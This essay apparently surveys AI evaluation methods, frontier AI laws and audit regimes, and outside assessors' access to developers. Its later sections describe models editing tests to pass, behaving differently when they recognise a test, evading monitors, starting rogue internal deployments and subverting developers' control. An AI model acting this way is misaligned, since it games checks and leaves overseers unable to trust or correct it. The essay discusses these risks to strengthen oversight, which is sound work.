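If ability and difficulty are equal, P is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

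The accounting model succeeds with probability 0.2, or odds of one to four, so its ability is ln 4, or about 1.39 units, below the task's difficulty. On a task two units easier, its ability is 0.61 units above the difficulty, and the formula gives a success probability of about 0.65. The other three schools have no comparable way to predict the result on a task that nobody has tried. A firm with many easier reconciliations might find this prediction the most useful of the four answers.

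However, one task can't show that the curve has this shape, or that easy and hard reconciliations require the same ability. Somebody also has to decide what "two units easier" means. NIST estimated how hard the science questions in a benchmark called GPQA-Diamond were for its 22 models. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. An accountant may be just as unreliable at judging which books are easier for a model.

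Zhou and colleagues try to solve this problem by defining difficulty without using any model's results. They wrote 18 scales, each from 0 to "5 and above", with a description and examples for every level. Eleven of the scales cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

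The study then went as follows:

1. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks.
2. The researchers gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand on every scale.
3. They fitted a curve to each plot and took the model's ability to be the level at which it succeeded half the time. An ability of 4 therefore doesn't mean that a model can do everything at level 4.
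4. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict from a question's levels whether the model would get it right.

The researchers measured the predictions using AUROC, the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen question that the model got right above one that it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks. On entirely new benchmarks, the hardest and most realistic condition, it fell to 0.75. That was still better than two rival methods that worked directly from the text of the questions, but a prediction about any one question could still easily be wrong.

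Microsoft's article about the work, *ADeLe*, puts the method's accuracy on new tasks at roughly 88% for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the 2025 paper is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but AUROC does not measure the share of predictions that are correct.

The scales also exposed weaknesses in benchmarks. A civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also required many other abilities. Some benchmarks make questions harder just by combining several easy ones, so a model that gets nine out of ten additions right may get no credit, although the arithmetic is no harder. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second is more demanding.

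Few of the questions were extremely hard or involved the long, interactive work that agents do. The best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, dates from 2024. So the method has so far been tested most thoroughly on tasks that matter less for the strongest current models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on the same scales to measure what models tend to do as well as what they can do.

The school's reliance on human psychology is a deeper problem. A person who can add 47 and 85 can normally do so however the question is worded, but an AI model may not be able to. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding evaluations in an explicit theory of capability, describes this mismatch between how models behave and what tests for people assume. An estimate of a model's ability is less useful if that ability varies with the wording of the question.

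### Do the four schools still fit?

A year after Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Burden and colleagues arrived at six groups, which they call paradigms. They labelled more than 125 papers by their goals, their methods and who did the work.

| Paradigm (2025) | Papers | Nearest school (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 (57%) | Aggregate benchmark |
| Exploratory | 18 (14%) | Cognitive, in part |
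| Construct-oriented | 15 (12%) | Cognitive |
| Evals | 13 (10%) | Evals |
| TEVV | 10 (7.9%) | TEVV |
| Real-world impact | 4 (3.2%) | None |

Some papers are counted twice, and Burden and colleagues chose the sample for variety, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to the field.

Every assessor has to summarize a wide range of possible behaviour, and much of the disagreement over the accounting model arises because they do this differently. Benchmarkers report the average, evals researchers and TEVV assessors usually look at the extremes, and construct-oriented researchers report how success changes with the task.

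The longer list splits the cognitive school in two. Construct-oriented researchers measure an underlying ability, as Zhou and colleagues do. Exploratory researchers start with a hunch about how a model works and design a few tests to check it. A well-known example is the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn that B is A. Three of the four people behind the six-way list also worked on the 18 scales, so they may divide the cognitive school more finely because they know it well.

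Real-world impact is a more important addition because it concerns how a model affects people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the most rigorous way to measure it, in which researchers randomly decide who gets access to AI and compare the results. The accounting firm could give the model to a random half of its staff. They might finish sooner because even a failed reconciliation is a useful draft, or later because they spend time looking for its mistakes. The firm couldn't predict which from any of the four earlier answers. Trials like this are slow, though, and a newer model may be released before the results are ready.

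The four schools are a good list of ways to test a model on its own, but they work less well for sorting organizations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues already had trouble placing Scale, a company with its own plan for testing and evaluation. NIST, their main example of TEVV, has since published statistical methods that estimate hidden abilities much as a psychometrician would. It also runs a programme that tests models on datasets developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (July 2026). Large developers routinely combine benchmarks with evals.

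The field has not settled on the six paradigms, which Burden and colleagues describe as one attempt to map it. When NIST asked for comments on its TEVV standard, Hugging Face (2025) replied that AI evaluation is not limited to TEVV and gave a list that closely matches the six. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses three categories: technical benchmarks, safety and alignment tests, and frameworks for whole systems. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) doesn't group evaluations into paradigms. It describes each one separately, including who made it, what it measures, where its data come from, how it works and how far to trust it. This is probably safer for anyone reading a single result, because the organization may not have followed its usual paradigm.

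### Which harms do assessors study?

An assessor's method also affects which harms they can find. One working recipe for a pathogen is enough to show that a model is dangerous, so searching for extreme outputs suits that risk. Bias in a tool that ranks job applicants may not show in any single ranking, so assessors have to compare results across thousands of applicants to find it. But assessors also choose which topics to study, and developers and outsiders choose differently.

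*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this difference. Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected 186 reports that developers had published when releasing models. They also collected 248 later sources, including academic papers and leaderboards. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers that tested rivals' models alongside their own.

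The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact. A report got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. Two people independently scored each of 390 items, and their scores were identical 85% of the time.

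Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted. A developer's report received a zero for every subject it left out, which happened about two-thirds of the time across the seven subjects. A third-party paper was counted only for the subjects it studied. The 2.64 therefore shows that third parties describe their tests in detail when they run them, not that they have covered every model. The figures for each subject are more informative.

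| Subject | Developers' release reports that leave it out | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

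A source that tested several models counts several times in the last column.

Outsiders do the most evaluations on subjects where they need nothing from the developer. Anyone with an account can ask a model for hateful text or compare its answers about different groups. But outsiders can't find out how much a developer paid the people who labelled its training data, and the table shows no outside evaluations of that subject.

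Google had the highest average of any developer, at 1.30, followed by Meta at 1.18. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI scored zero on all seven subjects across three releases. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about dangerous capabilities, so a low score here doesn't show that a company does little testing.

The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The mix of developers changed over that time, but the researchers also found declines within individual companies. Reporting on bias has fallen too, though less steadily. Meta described its bias tests thoroughly for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely in its latest release. Across all developers, the average score for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third.

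The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoid because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content gets more attention because it is easier to measure and an offensive answer can embarrass the company. One interviewee said companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect the business directly, or are legally required. Ten interviews are too few to represent the industry, but the answers fit the pattern in the reports.

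The scores measure how fully a report describes a test, so a detailed account of a bad test can get a 3. The study left out joint evaluations with groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, because these dealt with topics outside its seven subjects, such as biosecurity. It therefore shows large gaps in what developers publish about social harms, but it can't show whether testing for catastrophic risks caused those gaps.

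The researchers also did not try to cover what happens to people once a model is in use. Schwartz and colleagues call these second-order effects, and include changes in people's behaviour and in the workforce. Other researchers have begun to build tests closer to this subject. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), for instance, presents a platform for evaluating how AI affects the people who use it.

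### Which risks should come first?

One reason to put catastrophic risks first is that some mistakes can't be corrected. If a hiring tool is biased, its owner can repair it and compensate the applicants, but nobody can undo an engineered pandemic. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, but by then it is much harder to change. Assessors who wait for better evidence of a catastrophic risk may get it only after the catastrophe has happened.

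The table shows hundreds of outside evaluations of bias, and outsiders could run nearly all of them on a public model. Tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons may need a version without its usual filters, as SecureBio's did, and only the developer can supply that. So if outside experts get three weeks with an unreleased model, there is a good case for using that time on tests that nobody can run later.

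The strength of this position depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a new model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, which would justify a lot of testing. If the chance is really 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is one death, and the same testers could probably do more good elsewhere. No current eval can distinguish these two cases. A virology exam measures what a model knows, but the chance of an attack also depends on how many people would attempt one and what other obstacles they would face.

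People who put present harms first avoid most of this uncertainty. Biased or abusive answers and leaks of personal data already affect people, and researchers can count them. Because so many products share one foundation model, even a small disparity may affect millions of decisions. The people harmed, such as data labellers in poorer countries, often have little influence over the company. Developers' own reports strengthen this argument because they show that companies can publish such information and that some have stopped.

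Unlike a pandemic, which would be impossible to miss, bias can go unnoticed for years unless somebody tests for it. An applicant whom a biased model ranks fortieth, for example, never sees the ranking that a fair model would have produced. This weakens the objection that courts, customers and journalists can deal with ordinary harms after release, because they can do so only if somebody notices.

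Weidinger and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, argue against separating the evaluation of established harms, such as bias, from that of emerging risks, such as AI-assisted bioweapons. When they evaluated the Gemini models, they found that much the same methods, infrastructure and institutions worked for both. For example, before a release decision they run "assurance evaluations" with prompts that the model's development team hasn't seen. This protects against the team tuning the model to the test, whether the test is about hate speech or pathogens.

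Their experience is a good reason to share tools and staff, and Google ranked highest on social impact, which suggests that a company can work on both kinds of harm. But assessors who are short of time still have to choose what to test first. Internal priorities and Google's voluntary commitments to the White House partly guided the team's choice.

The conflict is real where both sides need the same scarce resource, such as skilled testers or a few weeks with an unreleased model, but much of the missing social information can be gathered without it. A developer can find out how many data labellers it hired, in which countries and on what terms, and publish the answer without taking virologists away from biosecurity tests. Energy use is somewhat harder to report, because emissions depend on where the data centre is and some computing providers won't tell even their own customers. Privacy is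 more difficult still. Reuel and colleagues found that reliable methods for assessing it are lacking, so researchers would first have to spend time developing the tests.

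## What do governments ask an assessment to show?

A law on frontier AI has to define the harms it covers, so legislators have partly decided which risks come first. California, New York and Illinois focus on catastrophic risk, which all three define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected a million applicants would fall outside this definition. The EU's AI Act (2024) uses a broader term, "systemic risk", which includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights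 or society as a whole.

An assessor also has to answer a different question under each set of rules:

- European Union: are the systemic risks from this model acceptable?
- California and New York: what did the developer test, and what did it find?
- Illinois, from 2028: did the developer follow the law and its own safety framework?
- The White House Accord: do the company's safety controls work as the company intended?
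- Britain: can a customer trust the people who checked the system?

### The European Union

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models too. The American states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore exceed the EU's threshold but not New York's.

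The developer of such a model must evaluate it using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented red teaming. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act does not specify who runs the tests, so a developer could do them all in-house.

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to convince the Commission another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

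Under the safety chapter, a developer works through these steps:

1. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept and writes the limits into its safety framework.
2. For every model, it considers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and looks for other systemic risks.
3. It evaluates the model, estimates each risk and compares the estimate with its limits.
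4. It releases the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards or holds the model back.
5. It sends the EU's AI Office a report of its results and reasoning by the time the model goes on the market.

A signatory must have independent outside evaluators test the model as well as its own staff, with two exceptions. It may skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process. It may also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, but they don't need a licence.

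The public sees less of these assessments than the regulator does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's, which go directly to regulators. Signatories to the EU's Code publish summaries only where doing so helps assess or reduce the risks.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes parts of the AI Act, along with the California and New York laws, as mainly requiring developers to assess and disclose their own risks. That description fits the Act but not the Code, under which outside evaluators test the model itself. An auditor in Illinois may never need to do that.

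The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

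### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their text. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard. They apply to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could therefore train a very powerful model and avoid most of the duties.

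California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the report must include the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of third parties, and must publish and follow a safety framework.

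Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, compares the three laws. The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
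| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The penalties are small by European standards. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue even for a developer that barely qualifies as large.

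California and New York do not require developers to have outsiders assess their models. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer's framework must describe in detail how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and each transparency report must state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can lawfully report that none took part, unless it committed to using them in its framework. A developer that violates its own framework can face a penalty, but only if the state's attorney general learns of the violation.

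Illinois lawmakers added somebody whose job is to find out. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, a large developer must hire a third party every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor has to decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the duties to publish a framework, follow it and report on new models. The audit report must also:

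- describe any material departures from the rules, the reasons for them and possible improvements;
- assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety;
- list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest;
- explain the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

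The auditor must have shown that it is competent to do the work and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so Goodfire probably couldn't audit Anthropic. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest" or create a licensing system for auditors.

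The developer writes much of the standard the auditor judges it by. Its framework has to cover ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds and manages the risks of using its models internally, but the law leaves the thresholds to the company. One developer might promise to run a full set of biological tests before every release, while another promises to run them "where appropriate". If the first developer misses one test, its auditor may have to report a departure from the rules, while the second could skip several and still get a clean report.

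### The White House Accord

At the federal level, companies still regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives much of the text, in which each company commits to four layers of controls:

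1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
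4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accept that turning the steps into law may make sense later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

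The text had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

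The auditors' task is also unclear. Under the September text, they assess whether a company's controls work as intended. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in December the White House described an internal team and an external auditor who would "monitor model safety", which sounds like a much larger, continuing job. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could also cover very different work, from attacking a company's filters to checking the records of earlier tests.

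Even a thorough assessor could give a misleadingly good report, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If it designed a filter to stop 80% of dangerous requests and the filter stops 80%, the control works as intended. The Accord leaves the company to decide whether 80% is enough, and does not require it to publish the findings.

The Accord is unlikely to exempt any developer from the Illinois audit. A developer may comply with the Illinois law by meeting an equivalent federal standard designated by the state, which could be a law or a guidance document. But the standard must include incident reporting and independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. The Accord does not require incident reporting and has no detailed rules for audits.

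A federal agency may also want to examine a model itself. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes a June order under which the government asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Latham & Watkins calls the review process voluntary.

### Britain

The British government has concentrated on the people who sell AI assurance. Its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) does not require frontier developers to buy assurance. The government considered formally certifying assurance providers but judged that it was too early. Instead, it planned to bring together a group to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills assurers need and work out what information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The UK AI Security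 Institute assesses frontier models by agreement with their developers.

This approach avoids writing a bad standard into law, and a hospital or bank that wants to check an AI product may benefit from better-trained assessors. But a frontier developer that doesn't want an outside assessment can decline one.

### One test under several rules

In this example, the developer of the fictional model Heron is large enough to fall under all the state laws and has signed both the European Code and the Accord. Shortly before release, its staff send the finished product 500 requests for help with biological weapons, and the filters block all of them. The system card gives the result and states that no outsiders took part. In its framework, the developer promises exactly this in-house test, and outside help only when its own staff lack the expertise.

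In New York, the developer has met its obligations for this risk. A system card counts as a transparency report, the summary is accurate, and the test is the one the developer promised in its framework. Much the same is true in California.

In Europe, the same result isn't enough, because no independent evaluator tested Heron and neither exception applies. The developer would also need to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and 500 blocked requests can't show that on their own. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If people sent Heron 10,000 similar requests a month, about 60 could get through. The developer would then have to work out how much harm those 60 answers might do.

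Under the Accord, the test counts as one of the company's own checks, and an outside auditor or evaluator still has to assess the filters. In Illinois from 2028, the company could include the result in its transparency report, but the result couldn't replace the audit. The auditor would ask for evidence that the test took place as promised, and might never send Heron a request.

Now suppose that 40 of the 500 requests get through. The developer may still comply with the New York law if it publishes the figure honestly and reviews its safeguards as its framework requires, provided that Heron has not exceeded any limit set in the framework. An Illinois auditor could also find full compliance. Under the European Code, the developer would have to judge that an 8% failure rate left an acceptable risk before it released Heron, and defend that judgement to the AI Office. Even a good result can fall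 short in Europe if the wrong tester produced it.

### Should the law require audits?

The case for mandatory audits starts with the weakness of disclosure, since a transparency report contains the developer's summary of its own tests. Materially false or misleading statements are illegal in New York and Illinois, but the people most likely to spot one work for the company. Illinois protects safety staff who report violations. With an annual audit, the state doesn't have to wait for an employee to take that risk, because the auditor must look for violations and has a right to see the unredacted documents.

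Mandatory audits could also help companies that want a serious examination. A developer that volunteers for one pays for it and may have to publish bad news, while a rival that buys an easy audit can make the same claim to customers. Auditors face the same pressure. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't". The head of the assessment firm Schellman similarly complains of a "giant loophole" in the Accord (Desai, *Schellman CEO*, 2026). Both work in an industry that would gain from such rules, but cheap and superficial audits would be a problem for the public too.

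The main objection is that auditors have no agreed standard to apply. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to detailed rules developed over decades, but frontier AI has nothing comparable. If a developer's framework includes a promise of "rigorous testing" for biological risk, one auditor might accept a set of 200 exam questions while another insists on a trial with human novices. They could reach opposite verdicts without either breaking a rule, and the developer would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

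Qualified auditors are also scarce. Latham & Watkins warn that accountants and compliance consultants may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. California's legislators considered this problem earlier, in a draft of *SB 53* that would have required annual audits only from 2030, to give a "nascent industry" time to grow, according to an Assembly committee's analysis. The final law does not require audits.

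Many useful checks seem to need no theory of what makes a model safe. An auditor can find out whether a developer ran the test it promised, whether it did so before the release, and whether the published score matches the records. These are factual questions, so two competent auditors should usually agree on the answers. Such checks cover a large part of what Illinois requires, but they don't help an auditor apply words such as "rigorous" or "adequate", or judge whether the promised test was any good.

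Another reply is that standards tend to develop after people start doing audits. From 1933, American companies that offered shares to the public had to provide independently audited accounts, although the accounting profession had no formal auditing standards yet. But in 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of assets. Its auditors had followed normal practice, which didn't include checking that the goods in the company's warehouses existed. The profession adopted that check the following year. Early audits of AI developers will probably have similar gaps, and given the risks these laws cover, waiting for a disaster to reveal the gaps would be a poor way to improve the standard.

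Opponents can also argue that a weak audit may be worse than none if people mistake it for proof of safety. A customer who reads that an independent auditor found Heron's developer "substantially compliant" may not realize that the company wrote most of the promises the auditor checked. The Illinois law offers some protection by requiring the published report to explain the auditor's methods. Once several developers have published reports, outsiders can compare them and ask why one auditor repeated a company's tests while another only read the paperwork. However, developers may redact trade secrets and security details, which could include the information needed for this comparison.

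The objection about standards is therefore strong against a law that would make auditors certify a model as safe, but much weaker against one that makes them check a developer's factual claims. Illinois could start with those checks in 2028 without waiting for agreement on the rest. To get more from the audits, legislators would have to make the frameworks more specific, for instance by requiring every developer to name its tests and the results that would stop a release.

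## How much may outside assessors see, and who decides?

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will have the right to see a developer's unredacted documents, and the EU's AI Office can already demand them. Most other outside assessors see only what the developer agrees to show them. This limits what they can conclude. For example, they can't learn how a company monitors its internal agents by testing its public chatbot.

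### What can an assessor claim at each level?

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether the fictional model Heron cheats at programming, for example by editing the tests that check its code. With an ordinary account on the public interface, the assessor could set Heron 200 tasks. If Heron cheated on six, the assessor could claim that the product on sale that week cheated on 3% of these tasks. But the assessor couldn't tell whether filters had blocked other attempts, and the developer might change the product the next day.

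An assessor who tests a model before its release can report problems while the developer still has time to fix them. Some developers also supply a version without the usual safeguards, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside groups tested GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks in the same way, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Even then, a low score can mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities. OpenAI warns that a standard harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, may be right for comparing systems but can understate an individual system's abilities.

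Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the raw text can help explain a good result. If Heron wrote "this looks like a test" before every honest answer, the assessor would have little reason to expect the same honesty in ordinary use. But the reasoning text may leave out what the assessor is looking for. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni about their dismissal from OpenAI, mentions a drop in the "monitorability" of the company's Astra-class models, meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

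Internal documents might reveal that Heron's training rewarded cheating, or that the developer ran its own test five times and published the best result. They also let outsiders check work that would be too expensive to repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download, it trained them further to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. It asked outside assessors to review the method and the results, then changed the procedure in response to their comments. A review like this can support the claim that the method was sound, but the reviewers have to trust that the company's records are complete.

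Assessors can use interviews to learn what nobody wrote down, such as why the company dropped a test or which alerts people tend to ignore. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received internal materials and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. An interview on its own shows only that an employee gave a certain account, so it is more useful for finding out which records to ask for.

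An assessor who works inside the company can compare all these accounts with the live systems, which could support a claim such as "the monitor covers nearly all of Heron's internal use, and somebody reads each alert within a day". But working inside the company doesn't guarantee enough access to do this. According to Charnock and colleagues, when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to hand a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

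Outside assessors may be allowed to see information without being allowed to publish it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

### Is testing the final version too late?

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three problems with this:

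- A model can do serious damage during internal use, often long before release. It might start a rogue deployment inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. A test of the finished model can't show whether the company's monitors cover every internal use, or how staff respond to an alert.
- The model may recognize the test and behave differently.

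Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face break-in. A test of the finished model might have revealed the same tendency, but only after the damage was done.

Apollo sells evaluations, so it would gain if developers accepted this argument. But METR, which takes no money from developers, had warned in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before their public release. The argument is against relying only on tests run shortly before a launch. Those tests still catch faults in the product, as SecureBio's did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

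Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) makes the argument more specific. It concerns subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence before it can safely continue, and each calls for different evidence:

1. Training did not reward subversion. An assessor would need the training tasks, the scoring rules and snapshots of the unfinished model.
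2. Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion. This requires the model itself, preferably with its raw reasoning.
3. No model attempted subversion during internal use. The evidence for this is in the company's logs and monitoring alerts.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, somebody would notice. An assessor would have to examine both the reasoning and the systems that monitor it.

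Ordinary pre-release testing addresses only the second claim. The third is especially hard to verify, because a single missed incident would make it false, and assessors can't rule one out from a few selected logs.

### The programmes of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded assessors on a continuing basis. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

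Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, and compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes many of OpenAI's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Programme | Length and staff | What the assessor examines | What it may publish |
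|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Ongoing; six people | Internal systems, with employee-like access | Its own reports; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Four months; six people | Whether models subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| OpenAI with METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run, then OpenAI's monitoring | Its own reports, subject to redaction |
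| OpenAI with Transluce | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | One report, without results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work progresses |

The most obvious difference is duration. If a model started to misbehave in the seventh week, Transluce's pilot would already be over, but METR's staff at Anthropic could still investigate. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months.

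The assessors also differ in how freely they can choose what to examine. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, with access to material including checkpoints, records of what the model did, and the output of OpenAI's misalignment monitors. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. In the California report's terms, that would make it closer to a second-party assessment than a third-party one.

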